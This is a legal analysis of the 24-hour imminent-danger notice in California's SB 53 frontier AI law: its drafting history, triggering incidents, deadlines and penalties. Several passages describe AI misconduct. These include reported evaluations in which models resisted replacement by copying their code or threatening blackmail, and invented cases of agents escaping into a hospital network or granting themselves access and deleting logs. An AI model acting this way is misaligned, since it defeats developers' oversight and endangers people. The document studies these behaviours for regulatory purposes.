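# The 24-hour imminent-danger notice in California's SB 53: who receives it and whether they could act

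## What SB 53 requires, and of whom

Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the most powerful artificial intelligence models and the companies that train them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish safety documents, leave certain employees free to report dangers, and notify the authorities of "critical safety incidents", which the act defines as four kinds of event. A developer has 15 days to report such an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident puts people in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to disclose it to an authority that the act does not name.

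The statute covers the 24-hour notice in one sentence. The Legislature left mostly open who should get the notice and whether the recipient could do anything useful with it in time.

### The developers and the risk

*Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A company that has trained or begun training such a model is a frontier developer, so the act can cover a company before its model is finished. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

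Most of the paperwork falls on large frontier developers. They must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only a short transparency report with each new model, covering details such as its release date and intended uses. Developers of either size must report critical safety incidents and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

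"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning here. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
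- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in similar form, from lawful federal activity, and from harm the model did not materially contribute to. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. A disaster that killed 40 people and hurt nobody else would not meet the casualty threshold, though another part of the incident definition might still cover it. Two of the four kinds of reportable incident depend on the definition of risk, so it limits what anyone has to report as well as what large developers have to plan for.

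### Cal OES and the Attorney General

Cal OES must set up a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. It must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. It may also share reports with other parts of government. From 1 January 2027, it must give the Legislature and the Governor an anonymized annual summary. Cal OES can designate a federal law or guidance document as a substitute if the federal reporting standard is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses the substitute and meets it counts as complying with California's incident-reporting section, even if the federal rule doesn't require reports to California.

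Only the Attorney General can sue for the act's civil penalties. The Attorney General may also send incident reports to other officials, and publishes a separate annual summary of what whistleblowers have disclosed.

### Two deadlines, two recipients

Section 22757.13(c)(1) of the Business and Professions Code gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If the developer discovers that the incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", paragraph (2) gives it 24 hours to disclose the incident to "an authority". Police and other public safety bodies with jurisdiction are among the possible recipients, but whichever one the developer picks must be "appropriate based on the nature of that incident and as required by law". Paragraph (2) does not mention Cal OES, list agencies or provide a form, and the developer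 chooses the recipient.

### Where the 24-hour clause came from

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 of 2024, would have required developers to test their models, build in a way to shut them down and submit to outside audits. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of one or reasonably believing one had occurred, according to Inside Global Tech. Another version of the bill, which Plural Policy summarizes, would have sent the reports to a new Frontier Model Division. So a specialist recipient had been proposed before SB 53, and the Legislature dropped the idea.

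Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, and he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group published its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

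That report argues in part for "adverse event reporting", in which regulators in other fields collect reports of medical complications, equipment malfunctions and near misses after a product is in use. The group recommended making reporting mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. It reasoned that this hybrid system gathers the most evidence, narrows the gap between what companies and government know, and helps both to coordinate on fixes. This is an argument for learning from many reports over time. An alarm about a single incident still in progress needs a different argument, and the Assembly committee that later drew on the report for SB 53 quoted nothing from it on that point.

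Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, and the Senate passed it on 28 May, according to the timeline in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*. The Assembly later added the incident-reporting requirement, according to *SB 53* (2025) by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. The 8 July version still set a single 15-day deadline for reports to the Attorney General and had no separate rule for emergencies.

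The emergency rule entered the bill at the hearing of 16 July. The staff analysis for that hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), compared the bill's 15-day reporting deadline with the 72 hours in New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill then awaiting the governor's decision. The staff asked whether an effective response needed faster reporting, and whether the Attorney General was the right official to respond quickly to an imminent threat. They proposed a tiered system. A developer that found, for example, that its model had helped someone develop a bioweapon would alert law enforcement at once and still report to the Attorney General within 15 days. Wiener agreed to the amendment. The draft required disclosure "as soon as practicable, and in no event later than 24 hours", which was a little stricter than the wording that became law.

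By 5 September, the bill no longer included the first half of that phrase, only the outer limit. Cal OES had also replaced the Attorney General as the recipient of the 15-day report.

| Version | Ordinary report | Emergency notice | Developers bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Attorney General, 72 hours | None | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | Attorney General, 15 days | None | Over 10^26 operations |
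| SB 53 with the committee's amendments, 16 July 2025 | Attorney General, 15 days | "An authority", as soon as practicable and within 24 hours | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in annual revenue |
| SB 53, 5 September 2025 (enacted) | Cal OES, 15 days | "An authority", within 24 hours | Over 10^26 operations, whatever the revenue |

The only explanation for why the emergency notice should bypass Cal OES is secondhand. A second *SB 53* (2025) from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, prepared for a hearing on 11 September, repeated the committee's July reasoning almost word for word but replaced the Attorney General with Cal OES. The committee now wrote that law enforcement could respond swiftly "in ways OES may not be" able to.

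The argument made sense for the Attorney General, whose office mostly investigates and litigates, but it is much less obvious for Cal OES, whose job is handling emergencies. Cal OES also houses the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), the hub of the state government's cybersecurity work, as the Office of Senate Floor Analyses noted in its summary of existing law. The committee gave no reason for going around Cal OES, though there may be a good one, since Cal OES coordinates other agencies more than it acts on its own.

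The cost estimates also suggest that the agency receiving the reports was changed late. The September Senate analysis still estimated that the state Department of Justice would need about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year, then $2 million a year and eight staff, for work that included reviewing incident reports. By then the bill sent those reports to Cal OES, for which the analysis gave no figure. The Department of Justice estimate is probably left over from the earlier version.

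Outside groups seem to have paid little attention to the 24-hour notice. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations complained to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the 15-day reporting deadline left no flexibility for an investigation. The AI developer Anthropic supported the bill and listed the 15-day report among its merits. Neither letter mentions the 24-hour notice in the form the committee printed.

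### Common misreadings

Many published summaries of SB 53 name the wrong recipient for the 24-hour notice, usually because they merge two duties and treat Cal OES as the recipient for both. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, says developers must report "to Cal OES within 15 days of discovery or within 24 hours", with the shorter limit applying to imminent danger. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), by Kumayama, Levi and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, gives clients the same account, as does McGuireWoods (2025). An article in the National Law Review also describes the Cal OES window as shrinking from 15 days to 24 hours.

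The Office of Senate Floor Analyses made this mistake before the alerts appeared. In September 2025, before the bill became law, it described a reporting system "through OES" with a 15-day deadline and a 24-hour deadline for imminent threats.

The Assembly committee made the opposite error. Its September synopsis says the developer must report an imminent threat "to law enforcement within 24 hours". This looks like shorthand, since the same document reproduces the statutory wording correctly in its itemized account of the bill. It is still misleading, because the statute introduces law enforcement with "including", as only one example of "an authority".

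Some law firms correctly described who receives the notice. Mayer Brown (2025) repeated the statutory language in full, and Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) shortened it to "any appropriate agency".

A company that relied on the Goodwin or Skadden summary to write its emergency plan might list Cal OES as its only contact for an incident that was about to kill someone. Paragraph (2) does not rule out Cal OES, which may well be an appropriate authority for some incidents. But the developer would have to establish that for the incident at hand, and could not assume that one message to Cal OES fulfills both duties.

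A second error is to limit the reporting duty to large frontier developers. Both paragraphs of section 22757.13(c) bind "a frontier developer", with no revenue test. A start-up that has begun training a model above the computing threshold owes the 24-hour notice just as OpenAI or Google would, even if it has earned nothing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) correctly says the urgent notice goes to "appropriate authorities", but it assigns the incident-reporting duty to large frontier developers. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* describes the whole bill as focused narrowly on large frontier developers and as sparing smaller companies from immediate obligations. The confusion may come from the penalty section, which names only large frontier developers.

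## Which incidents trigger the 24-hour notice

A frontier developer owes the 24-hour notice only if an event is a critical safety incident, as defined in section 22757.11(d) of the Business and Professions Code, and poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A critical safety incident that poses no such risk requires only an ordinary 15-day report to Cal OES. If an event poses such a risk but is not a critical safety incident, SB 53 does not require a report.

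The main obstacle to triggering the notice is the requirement that there be a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds of incident require that some harm has already happened, so a danger that has hurt nobody usually won't qualify, however imminent it is.

Published summaries often misstate which incidents trigger the notice. CalMatters (2025), a nonprofit news outlet, says the 24-hour deadline applies whenever a company believes that some risk imminently threatens death or injury. This omits the requirement that a reportable incident has occurred, and so describes a much broader duty than the statute's. A press release from Senator Wiener's office, on the California Senate website, gives "model-enabled CBRN threats, major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of reportable incidents (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Under the enacted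 text, none of those is reportable on its own until harm follows. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary makes the duty too narrow, because it lists three kinds of incident and leaves out deception by a model, the only kind that can occur before any harm.

### The four kinds of incident

The California Legislature defined a critical safety incident as any of four things. The last column of the table shows how the bill treated each one on 8 July 2025, before amendments narrowed it.

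| Kind of incident | Wording in the act | Must harm have happened already? | The bill on 8 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights that "results in death or bodily injury" | Yes, death or bodily injury | Any unauthorized access, with or without harm |
| Catastrophic harm | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Yes, though the amount is unclear | Same wording |
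| Loss of control | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Yes, death or bodily injury | Damage to money or property also counted |
| Deception | A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | No | No need to show increased catastrophic risk |

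Weights are the numerical parameters a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's consent or safeguards. The act sets no time limit between the theft and the injury. If thieves copied a model's weights in March and used the model to hurt someone in November, the theft would arguably become a critical safety incident in November.

The clause on catastrophic harm is the hardest to interpret. On a strict reading, a catastrophic risk materializes only when the harm passes one of the act's thresholds, which are more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. On a looser reading, it materializes when the dangerous event begins, and the first few injuries count as harm resulting from it. Suppose a terrorist releases a pathogen designed with help from a frontier model, and three people fall ill with hundreds more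 exposed. The developer's duty to give notice would already have begun on the looser reading, but on the strict reading it would not begin until there was a 51st victim.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, pointed out this ambiguity on 21 August in *Senate Bill 53* (2025), a letter opposing the bill. The group could not tell whether "harm" meant harm above the thresholds or "some other, undefined harm". The Legislature amended the bill about two weeks later but did not change the phrase.

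The looser reading seems better. The act requires courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes, and it finds that timely reports keep public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The separate word "harm" would also add very little if "materialization" already meant more than 50 casualties. Still, a developer's lawyer could reasonably reply that a risk of 51 casualties has not materialized when three people are ill.

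Catastrophic harm can also be purely financial. A model that carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and destroyed $2 billion of equipment would cause a critical safety incident even if no one was injured. If that equipment kept drinking water safe, its loss could also create the imminent danger that triggers the 24-hour notice.

The act does not define "loss of control". The phrase ordinarily means that a model is acting outside the control of its developer or user, which excludes a model that follows a malicious user's instructions. If criminals direct a model to attack a hospital and one patient is injured, the model has stayed under its user's control, so the injury could count only as catastrophic harm. That would require a foreseeable risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and an attack with "no meaningful human oversight". An attack that criminals controlled manually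 would probably fail the second requirement even if it met the first.

### Deception, and the exclusion for evaluations

Deception is the only kind of critical safety incident that requires no harm, but the clause covering it is narrow. The model has to deceive its own developer, so lying to a user or another company doesn't count. The deception must be used to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is again defined by the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion.

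The act gives no baseline for "increased". The natural one is the developer's own most recent risk assessment, but a developer that had already rated the risk as high might then find less of an increase to report. SB 53 does not require smaller frontier developers to assess catastrophic risk, so they might have no baseline.

The clause excludes deception that occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Developers and outside researchers often test models in situations designed to encourage deception. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described several of these experiments in its September analysis. In one, a model due for replacement inserted its code into the computer meant for the new version. In another, Anthropic's researchers gave a model information that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and the model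 indicated that it intended to blackmail him. Requiring companies to report every such result would give them a reason to run fewer tests.

The exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, so it would not obviously cover a model that hid its actions from its developer during a test of hacking skill. It also applies only to the deception clause. The clauses on model weights, catastrophic harm and loss of control contain no exception for testing, so if a model breaks out of an evaluation and injures somebody, the incident still counts as a loss of control causing bodily injury.

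### How the bill came to require harm

The 24-hour notice entered the bill in July 2025, when the definition of a critical safety incident was much wider. The weights clause did not require harm. The amendments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out for its July hearing also added a fifth kind of incident, in which a model first reached a danger threshold set in the developer's own safety protocol.

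By September the bill no longer included the fifth kind of incident. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes that had narrowed the bill to address opposition concerns, including one that limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Few people outside the Capitol seem to have remarked on this change. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online forum post, notes that the phrase "death or bodily injury" arrived with the late amendments, but its short summary omits that condition from the clause on model weights.

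The committee kept its example of a developer discovering that its model had helped with a bioweapon, even as the definition of an incident narrowed. Under the July definition, that discovery could have qualified as the fifth kind of incident if it showed for the first time that the model had crossed the developer's threshold for help with weapons. Under the enacted definition, it doesn't qualify until the weapon hurts someone, unless the model also deceived its developer.

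California courts may look at committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous, so a lawyer could cite the example as evidence of what the Legislature wanted. It probably wouldn't be enough, because the lawyer could argue about how much harm the word "harm" requires but could hardly argue that it requires none.

The act has a wider version of the weights clause in Section 1107 of the Labor Code, which defines "critical safety incident" separately to identify which employees get whistleblower protection. Under that definition, unauthorized access to weights counts if it results in death, injury, or "damage to, or loss of, property". The property wording may be left over from an earlier draft, but it weakens any argument that the reporting duty implicitly covers property loss from stolen weights, because the Legislature left those words out of the definition that governs reporting.

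### The undefined words

SB 53 does not define "discovers", "imminent", "bodily injury" or "serious physical injury". Other statutes and court decisions define the same or similar terms, but none of them governs SB 53, and a California court could decline to use any of their definitions.

A developer owes the notice only once it **discovers** both that a critical safety incident has occurred and that the incident poses an imminent risk. The Business Software Alliance asked whether discovery happens when a company "first suspects, reasonably believes, or confirms" an incident. The answer affects both whether the duty exists and when the 24 hours start. SB 1047 made a reasonable belief sufficient. SB 53 has no such phrase, which suggests that a developer needs something firmer than a suspicion.

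Under some reporting laws, the deadline also depends on what an organization should have known. California's workplace safety regulations require an employer to report a serious injury within eight hours of when it knows of the injury or would have known of it "with diligent inquiry". The federal rule on health data breaches similarly treats a breach as discovered on the first day the organization would have known of it through reasonable diligence.

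SB 53 does not mention diligence. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that covers how they identify critical safety incidents, so a large developer that ignored its own monitoring could be breaching that separate duty. A smaller frontier developer has no framework to breach, and it may never owe a notice if it never discovers an incident.

In California's law of self-defense, an **imminent** danger is one that a person must deal with instantly, and a fear of future harm is not enough. The US Supreme Court interpreted the word more broadly in *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), an environmental case about a federal waste statute that refers to an "imminent and substantial endangerment". The Court required a threat that exists now, but accepted that its effects might come later.

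The choice matters for a pathogen that takes two weeks to make people ill. A developer could argue that the deaths are too far off to be imminent under the self-defense meaning, but under the *Meghrig* meaning the danger is imminent as soon as people are exposed. The *Meghrig* meaning makes more sense for a law about warnings, since a warning is most useful when there is still time before the harm.

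Federal workplace safety law has a third approach that would fit SB 53 well. It treats a danger as imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm immediately, or before the government's ordinary enforcement procedures could remove it. If SB 53 used this test, a developer's staff would ask whether someone could die before an ordinary 15-day report did any good, a question they could answer even in the middle of the night.

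**Bodily injury and serious physical injury.** The act uses "bodily injury" for the incidents involving weights and loss of control, "serious injury" for catastrophic risk, and "serious physical injury" for the 24-hour notice. Courts usually presume that different words in a statute have different meanings, and here the difference can be large. For example, a federal criminal statute on tampering with consumer products defines "bodily injury" to include cuts, bruises and any other injury to the body, "no matter how temporary", while "serious bodily injury" must involve a substantial risk of death, extreme pain, or lasting disfigurement or impairment. California's workplace safety law defines "serious injury" similarly, with examples such as an amputation or the loss of an eye, but it also includes most injuries that require a hospital stay.

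By analogy, a bruise could be enough to make a loss of control reportable, but the 24-hour notice would require a threat of far worse harm. The threat need only be to one person, because the notice sets no minimum number. The figure of more than 50 people is part of the definition of catastrophic risk.

A loss of control counts as an incident because it has already injured someone, whereas the 24-hour notice depends on an injury that may still happen. If an out-of-control model hurt a worker last week and engineers have since shut it down permanently, the developer must report the incident to Cal OES within 15 days but doesn't have to give anyone a 24-hour notice.

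### Four invented cases

Thieves could break into a frontier developer and copy the weights of a model that can give expert-level help with biological weapons, and the company's security team could confirm the theft the same evening. If nobody had been hurt, SB 53 would require neither a 24-hour notice nor a 15-day report, because unauthorized access to model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The company would probably still call the FBI, but the act would not require it to.

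The loss of valuable property doesn't make the theft a catastrophic risk, because such a risk has to involve an action by the model itself, such as carrying out an unsupervised cyberattack or evading control, and here the thieves were human. The analysis would be harder if the model had copied its own weights to an outside server. That could count as evading its developer's control, and SB 53 defines property to include intangible property. Someone could then argue that the developer had lost an asset worth more than $1 billion, though the developer would answer that it still has the original. If the model had deceived the company's monitoring to escape, the deception clause would offer a stronger argument.

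**A model out of control in a hospital.** A developer gives an AI agent (a model that can take actions on computers by itself) a routine task on the developer's own servers. The agent escapes its intended environment, enters a hospital's network and disrupts the system that controls the infusion pumps. A wrong drug dose injures one patient, and other patients are still connected to the pumps.

This case meets both conditions because a loss of control has caused bodily injury and the patients still on the pumps could die within hours. The developer must disclose the incident to an appropriate authority within 24 hours and report it to Cal OES within 15 days.

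An hour earlier in this scenario, the agent is in the hospital's network and the pumps are malfunctioning, but the nurses have caught every error so far. Because no patient has been injured, there is no critical safety incident and no duty to notify anyone, even though this is when a warning could do the most good.

The hospital case also shows a practical problem with the incident gate, which is that the developer may not know anyone was hurt. The developer has logs placing its agent in the hospital's network, while the hospital knows that a patient received the wrong dose but may think a pump failed. Neither can connect the intrusion to the injury until they share what they know, and SB 53 does not require the developer to contact the hospital. A developer that saw the intrusion but never learned of the injury could truthfully say that it had not discovered a critical safety incident.

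A developer's staff review a user's conversations and find that he has been growing a dangerous pathogen with step-by-step help from the model. Nobody is ill, but he writes that he plans to release it on Saturday.

The case would easily meet the imminent-danger requirement, but it isn't one of the types of incident the act covers. The user hasn't accessed or modified the model's weights. The model did what its user asked, so nobody lost control of it, and it did not deceive its developer. The risk may well be catastrophic, but it has not yet caused any harm. The act therefore requires no notice, even though the Assembly committee used almost exactly this situation to explain why the notice should exist.

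Small changes to the facts would change the answer in odd ways. If the user infected himself by accident, his illness might count as harm from a catastrophic risk on the looser reading of that clause. If the model had disguised the conversations to evade the developer's monitoring, the deception clause might apply. But if the instructions were publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, the risk from them would not count as catastrophic, and even a release that killed people might not be reportable.

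A developer uses its newest model to write software overnight. An engineer discovers that the model has given itself access to other company systems and deleted the log entries that recorded it. The model deceived its developer outside a test, and nobody has been hurt.

The case could pass the incident gate if the model's actions demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgment first, and reasonable people could disagree about it. The danger gate is harder to pass. A model with secret access to a company's code is alarming, but it isn't about to kill anyone, so the developer would probably owe only a 15-day report. If the deleted entries had concealed access to a chemical plant's controls, and the model had begun to change the pressure settings, the developer would owe the 24-hour notice before anyone was hurt. Of the four cases, only this one can lead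 to a 24-hour notice before any harm has occurred.

### Whether the trigger should be this narrow

The argument for a narrow trigger is mainly about false alarms. The Business Software Alliance warned that, under the definition in the bill in August 2025, a company would have had to report an incident if an employee briefly gained access to a model's weights through a clerical error and changed nothing. The group expected "over-notification" that would not improve safety, and said companies would have to divert staff from fixing a problem to reporting it while the incident was still unfolding.

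This argument has some merit. Large technology companies deal with attempted intrusions all the time, and few of them involve the dangers that SB 53 addresses. A police department notified of each one would soon stop reading the notices carefully. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complained in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in July that companies could face investigation over what a model "might enable" instead of what it had "demonstrably done". A harm requirement would also address this complaint by giving everyone a fact to check, which is whether the model caused an injury.

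But these objections are much stronger against the 15-day report than against the 24-hour notice. The clerical error would never have reached a police department under any version of the bill, because it posed no imminent risk of death. Nearly all ordinary hacking poses no such risk either. The imminent-danger requirement already excludes trivial events, so for emergencies the harm requirement mostly excludes serious ones that haven't hurt anyone yet. The Legislature could also have fixed the clerical error problem more narrowly, by excluding accidental access by employees but still covering deliberate theft.

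The requirement is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the act, which cites "emerging" risks as a reason for reporting. The Governor's working group had also pointed to the value of near misses, events in which nobody was hurt, in other industries' reporting systems. Cal OES has since treated even the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as below the reporting threshold.

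The notice needs some limit on which incidents trigger it. Many people talk to chatbots about suicide, and some of them are in immediate danger. If any imminent risk of death connected with a model triggered the notice, developers might have to send the police many private conversations that have nothing to do with frontier AI risks. This would make some of those people safer, but others would stop asking for help.

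The Legislature could, however, require the 24-hour notice before any harm occurs. It could keep the current definition for the 15-day report and, for the 24-hour notice only, also count stolen weights, a loss of control or weapons assistance when any of these poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The pathogen case would then trigger a notice, as would the hospital case in the hour before the patient is injured. The theft of weights would trigger one only if the developer had reason to think the thieves were about to use them. Developers would have to make more predictions under pressure, and some would be wrong. Because a large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million, most of the mistakes would probably be unnecessary notices.

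## How the 24-hour and 15-day deadlines fit together

It is unclear whether a developer that owes the 24-hour notice must also send Cal OES a 15-day report. The developer has by definition discovered a critical safety incident, which would seem to require the report. But section 22757.13(c)(1) of the Business and Professions Code, which sets the 15-day deadline, opens with "Subject to paragraph (2)", and paragraph (2) is the 24-hour notice. The phrase could mean that the notice replaces the report, or that the developer owes both.

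### Does the notice replace the report?

Lawyers use "subject to" to show which of two provisions prevails when they conflict. On the replacement reading, paragraph (1) is the general rule and paragraph (2) is an exception for emergencies. A lawyer could add that the phrase would have no purpose if both duties applied to the same incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* fits this reading, perhaps by accident, because it describes a duty to report within 15 days "unless" the incident poses an imminent risk, in which case faster obligations apply. McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* also presents the deadlines as alternatives, though it mistakenly says that Cal OES receives both reports.

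Under the actual text, the replacement reading would let developers leave the worst cases unreported to Cal OES. Suppose an escaped agent tampers with infusion pumps and injures a patient, as in the hospital case, and the developer calls the police within 24 hours but does nothing more. Cal OES would have no report to review or pass on to the Governor and federal agencies. Its annual summary would omit the case, because the summary covers only incidents Cal OES has reviewed. The police might mention the call to Cal OES, but SB 53 doesn't require them to.

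The developer more likely owes both notices. The two paragraphs don't conflict, since a company can call the police on Tuesday and file a form with Cal OES the following week. "Subject to" still has a use on this reading, because it stops a developer from treating the 15 days as permission to wait while someone's life is in danger. The California Legislature also applied paragraph (1) to "any critical safety incident" and used different verbs for the two duties ("report" to Cal OES, "disclose" to an authority).

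The replacement reading also produces arbitrary results. If a developer reports an incident to Cal OES on day 3 and discovers on day 10 that it endangers someone's life, Cal OES already has the report. If the developer instead discovers the danger on day 2, before reporting to Cal OES, Cal OES never gets a report. It is hard to see why the Legislature would want the state's records to depend on whether the developer discovers the danger before or after it reports the incident.

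The legislative history also supports this reading. The Assembly committee that proposed the emergency notice expected the developer to file the 15-day report as well, and nothing suggests that the Legislature later meant to drop it. The act's instruction to construe it liberally provides further support. A separate provision that makes the act's duties "cumulative" doesn't settle the question, because it concerns duties under other laws.

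Cal OES could remove most of the doubt by stating on its reporting form that a 24-hour notice doesn't excuse the 15-day report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists how to triage information about AI incidents among California's early choices. In the meantime, a sensible developer would file both, because treating the notice as a replacement for the Cal OES report would save a page of writing but risk a fine. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use.

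### When each clock starts

Paragraph (1) gives the developer 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident". Paragraph (2) requires notice "within 24 hours" but doesn't specify when that period starts. It most naturally starts when the developer discovers the imminent risk, because that discovery creates the duty. If it started when the developer discovered the incident, a developer that learned of the imminent risk on the third day would already be late.

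The hospital case shows how far apart the clocks can be. The dates and times below are invented.

| Time | What happens | Effect under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March 2027, 23:00 | A wrong dose injures a patient | A critical safety incident has occurred, but the developer doesn't know |
| Tuesday 2 March, 09:00 | An analyst at the developer finds logs showing that the agent changed pump settings | Probably none, since nobody at the developer knows of an injury |
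| Wednesday 3 March, 14:00 | The hospital confirms the injury, and engineers believe they have stopped the agent | The 15-day clock starts |
| Friday 5 March, 10:00 | Engineers find a second copy of the agent still changing doses | The 24-hour clock starts |
| Saturday 6 March, 10:00 | | The 24-hour notice is due |
| Thursday 18 March | | The 15-day report is due |

The developer could meet both deadlines and still leave the authorities uninformed until 107 hours after the first injury. If its engineers had realized on Wednesday afternoon that other patients were in danger, the notice would have been due at 14:00 on Thursday. The developer could call sooner, but the Legislature dropped "as soon as practicable" from the bill, so a developer that knows patients are in danger may legally wait until the 24th hour.

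Slow communication inside the company could delay both deadlines further. The duty falls on the "frontier developer", which will nearly always be a company, and the act doesn't specify which employees' knowledge counts. Suppose the hospital had told the analyst about the injury on Tuesday, and her message to a manager sat unread until Thursday. The company might argue that it discovered the incident only when the manager read the message. Courts often attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their jobs, so the argument could fail. It would be stronger if the analyst had reported only a suspicion and the company's procedures left the decision to a legal committee. In that case the 24 hours might not start until the committee agreed that the risk was imminent.

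Large frontier developers have some reason to move faster, because they can be fined for not following their own published safety frameworks. If a developer promised in its framework that staff would escalate any suspected injury within two hours, a two-day delay would itself be a violation. However, the act doesn't require a framework to include a time limit like this, and a cautious lawyer might advise leaving one out.

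### Penalties for silence

Section 22757.15 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation against a large frontier developer that "fails to report an incident as required by Section 22757.13". The amount depends on how severe the violation is. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum per violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

A large developer that told nobody about the hospital case would probably have committed two violations, one for each deadline, with a combined maximum penalty of $2 million. If the 24-hour deadline replaces the 15-day one, there would be only one violation. Breaking its own framework could add another.

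The different verbs help to show that the two duties are separate, but a developer could also use them to argue that the penalty for failing to "report" an incident doesn't cover a failure to "disclose" one. The Legislature could have prevented this argument by adding two words, though I don't expect it to succeed, since the penalty provision refers to the whole of section 22757.13 and the act calls for liberal construction.

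A frontier developer below the revenue threshold faces no civil penalty under SB 53 for missing either deadline. It must still meet them, and the act preserves remedies under other laws. An injured patient might sue for negligence and cite the company's failure to report as evidence. A public prosecutor might also try to sue under California's unfair competition law, which covers business practices that break other laws. Both options are less clear than a fine written into the act would be.

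This gap may have covered half the companies then known to be subject to the law. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, reported that as of 26 January 2026 the only publicly known frontier developers were xAI and OpenAI, and that only OpenAI was a large one. The real number was probably higher, because companies don't always disclose how much computing they use. A developer can cross the revenue threshold quickly, since its affiliates' revenue counts. But the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a fast-growing company could be training a very capable model for months before it could be fined for not reporting.

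### How a missed notice would come to light

SB 53 doesn't give Cal OES or the Attorney General any new power to inspect a developer's records, so a failure to report will come to light only if the developer admits it or someone else discovers it.

The 15-day report may not help much in checking whether a developer gave the 24-hour notice. The act requires four items on the form, but none covers whether anyone was in imminent danger or which authority the developer told. Cal OES could add both questions, since the list is a minimum. For now, the Attorney General would have no single agency to ask whether a notice had arrived, because the developer could have sent it to a county sheriff, the FBI or a public health department.

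The victim of an incident could also report it, as the hospital could with the pumps. But Cal OES doesn't have to review reports from the public, and the hospital may not know that an AI agent was responsible.

Employees are the most promising source. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, bars employers from retaliating against employees who tell a government or law enforcement agency about something they reasonably believe violates the law. LawAI concludes that this protects employees who report a missed 15-day report or 24-hour notice. For the notice, it adds that because of how the act defines an incident, the protection will usually apply only once some harm has occurred, except in cases of deception. Since the standard is reasonable belief, an employee who is honestly and reasonably mistaken should still be protected.

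The employee must also have some reason to think that the company didn't report the incident. An engineer may know that the agent reached the pumps without knowing whether the company's lawyers called the sheriff. LawAI argues that the law therefore gives companies a reason to tell their staff when they have reported an incident, which seems right. But LawAI assumes that the 24-hour notice goes to Cal OES. Since the notice can go to any appropriate authority, an employee would find it harder to check whether the company sent it than LawAI suggests.

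Whistleblowing also works better for punishing a missed notice than for replacing one. The developer hasn't missed the deadline until the 24 hours are over, so an employee who wants to raise the alarm in the fifth hour can report the danger but not a missed notice.

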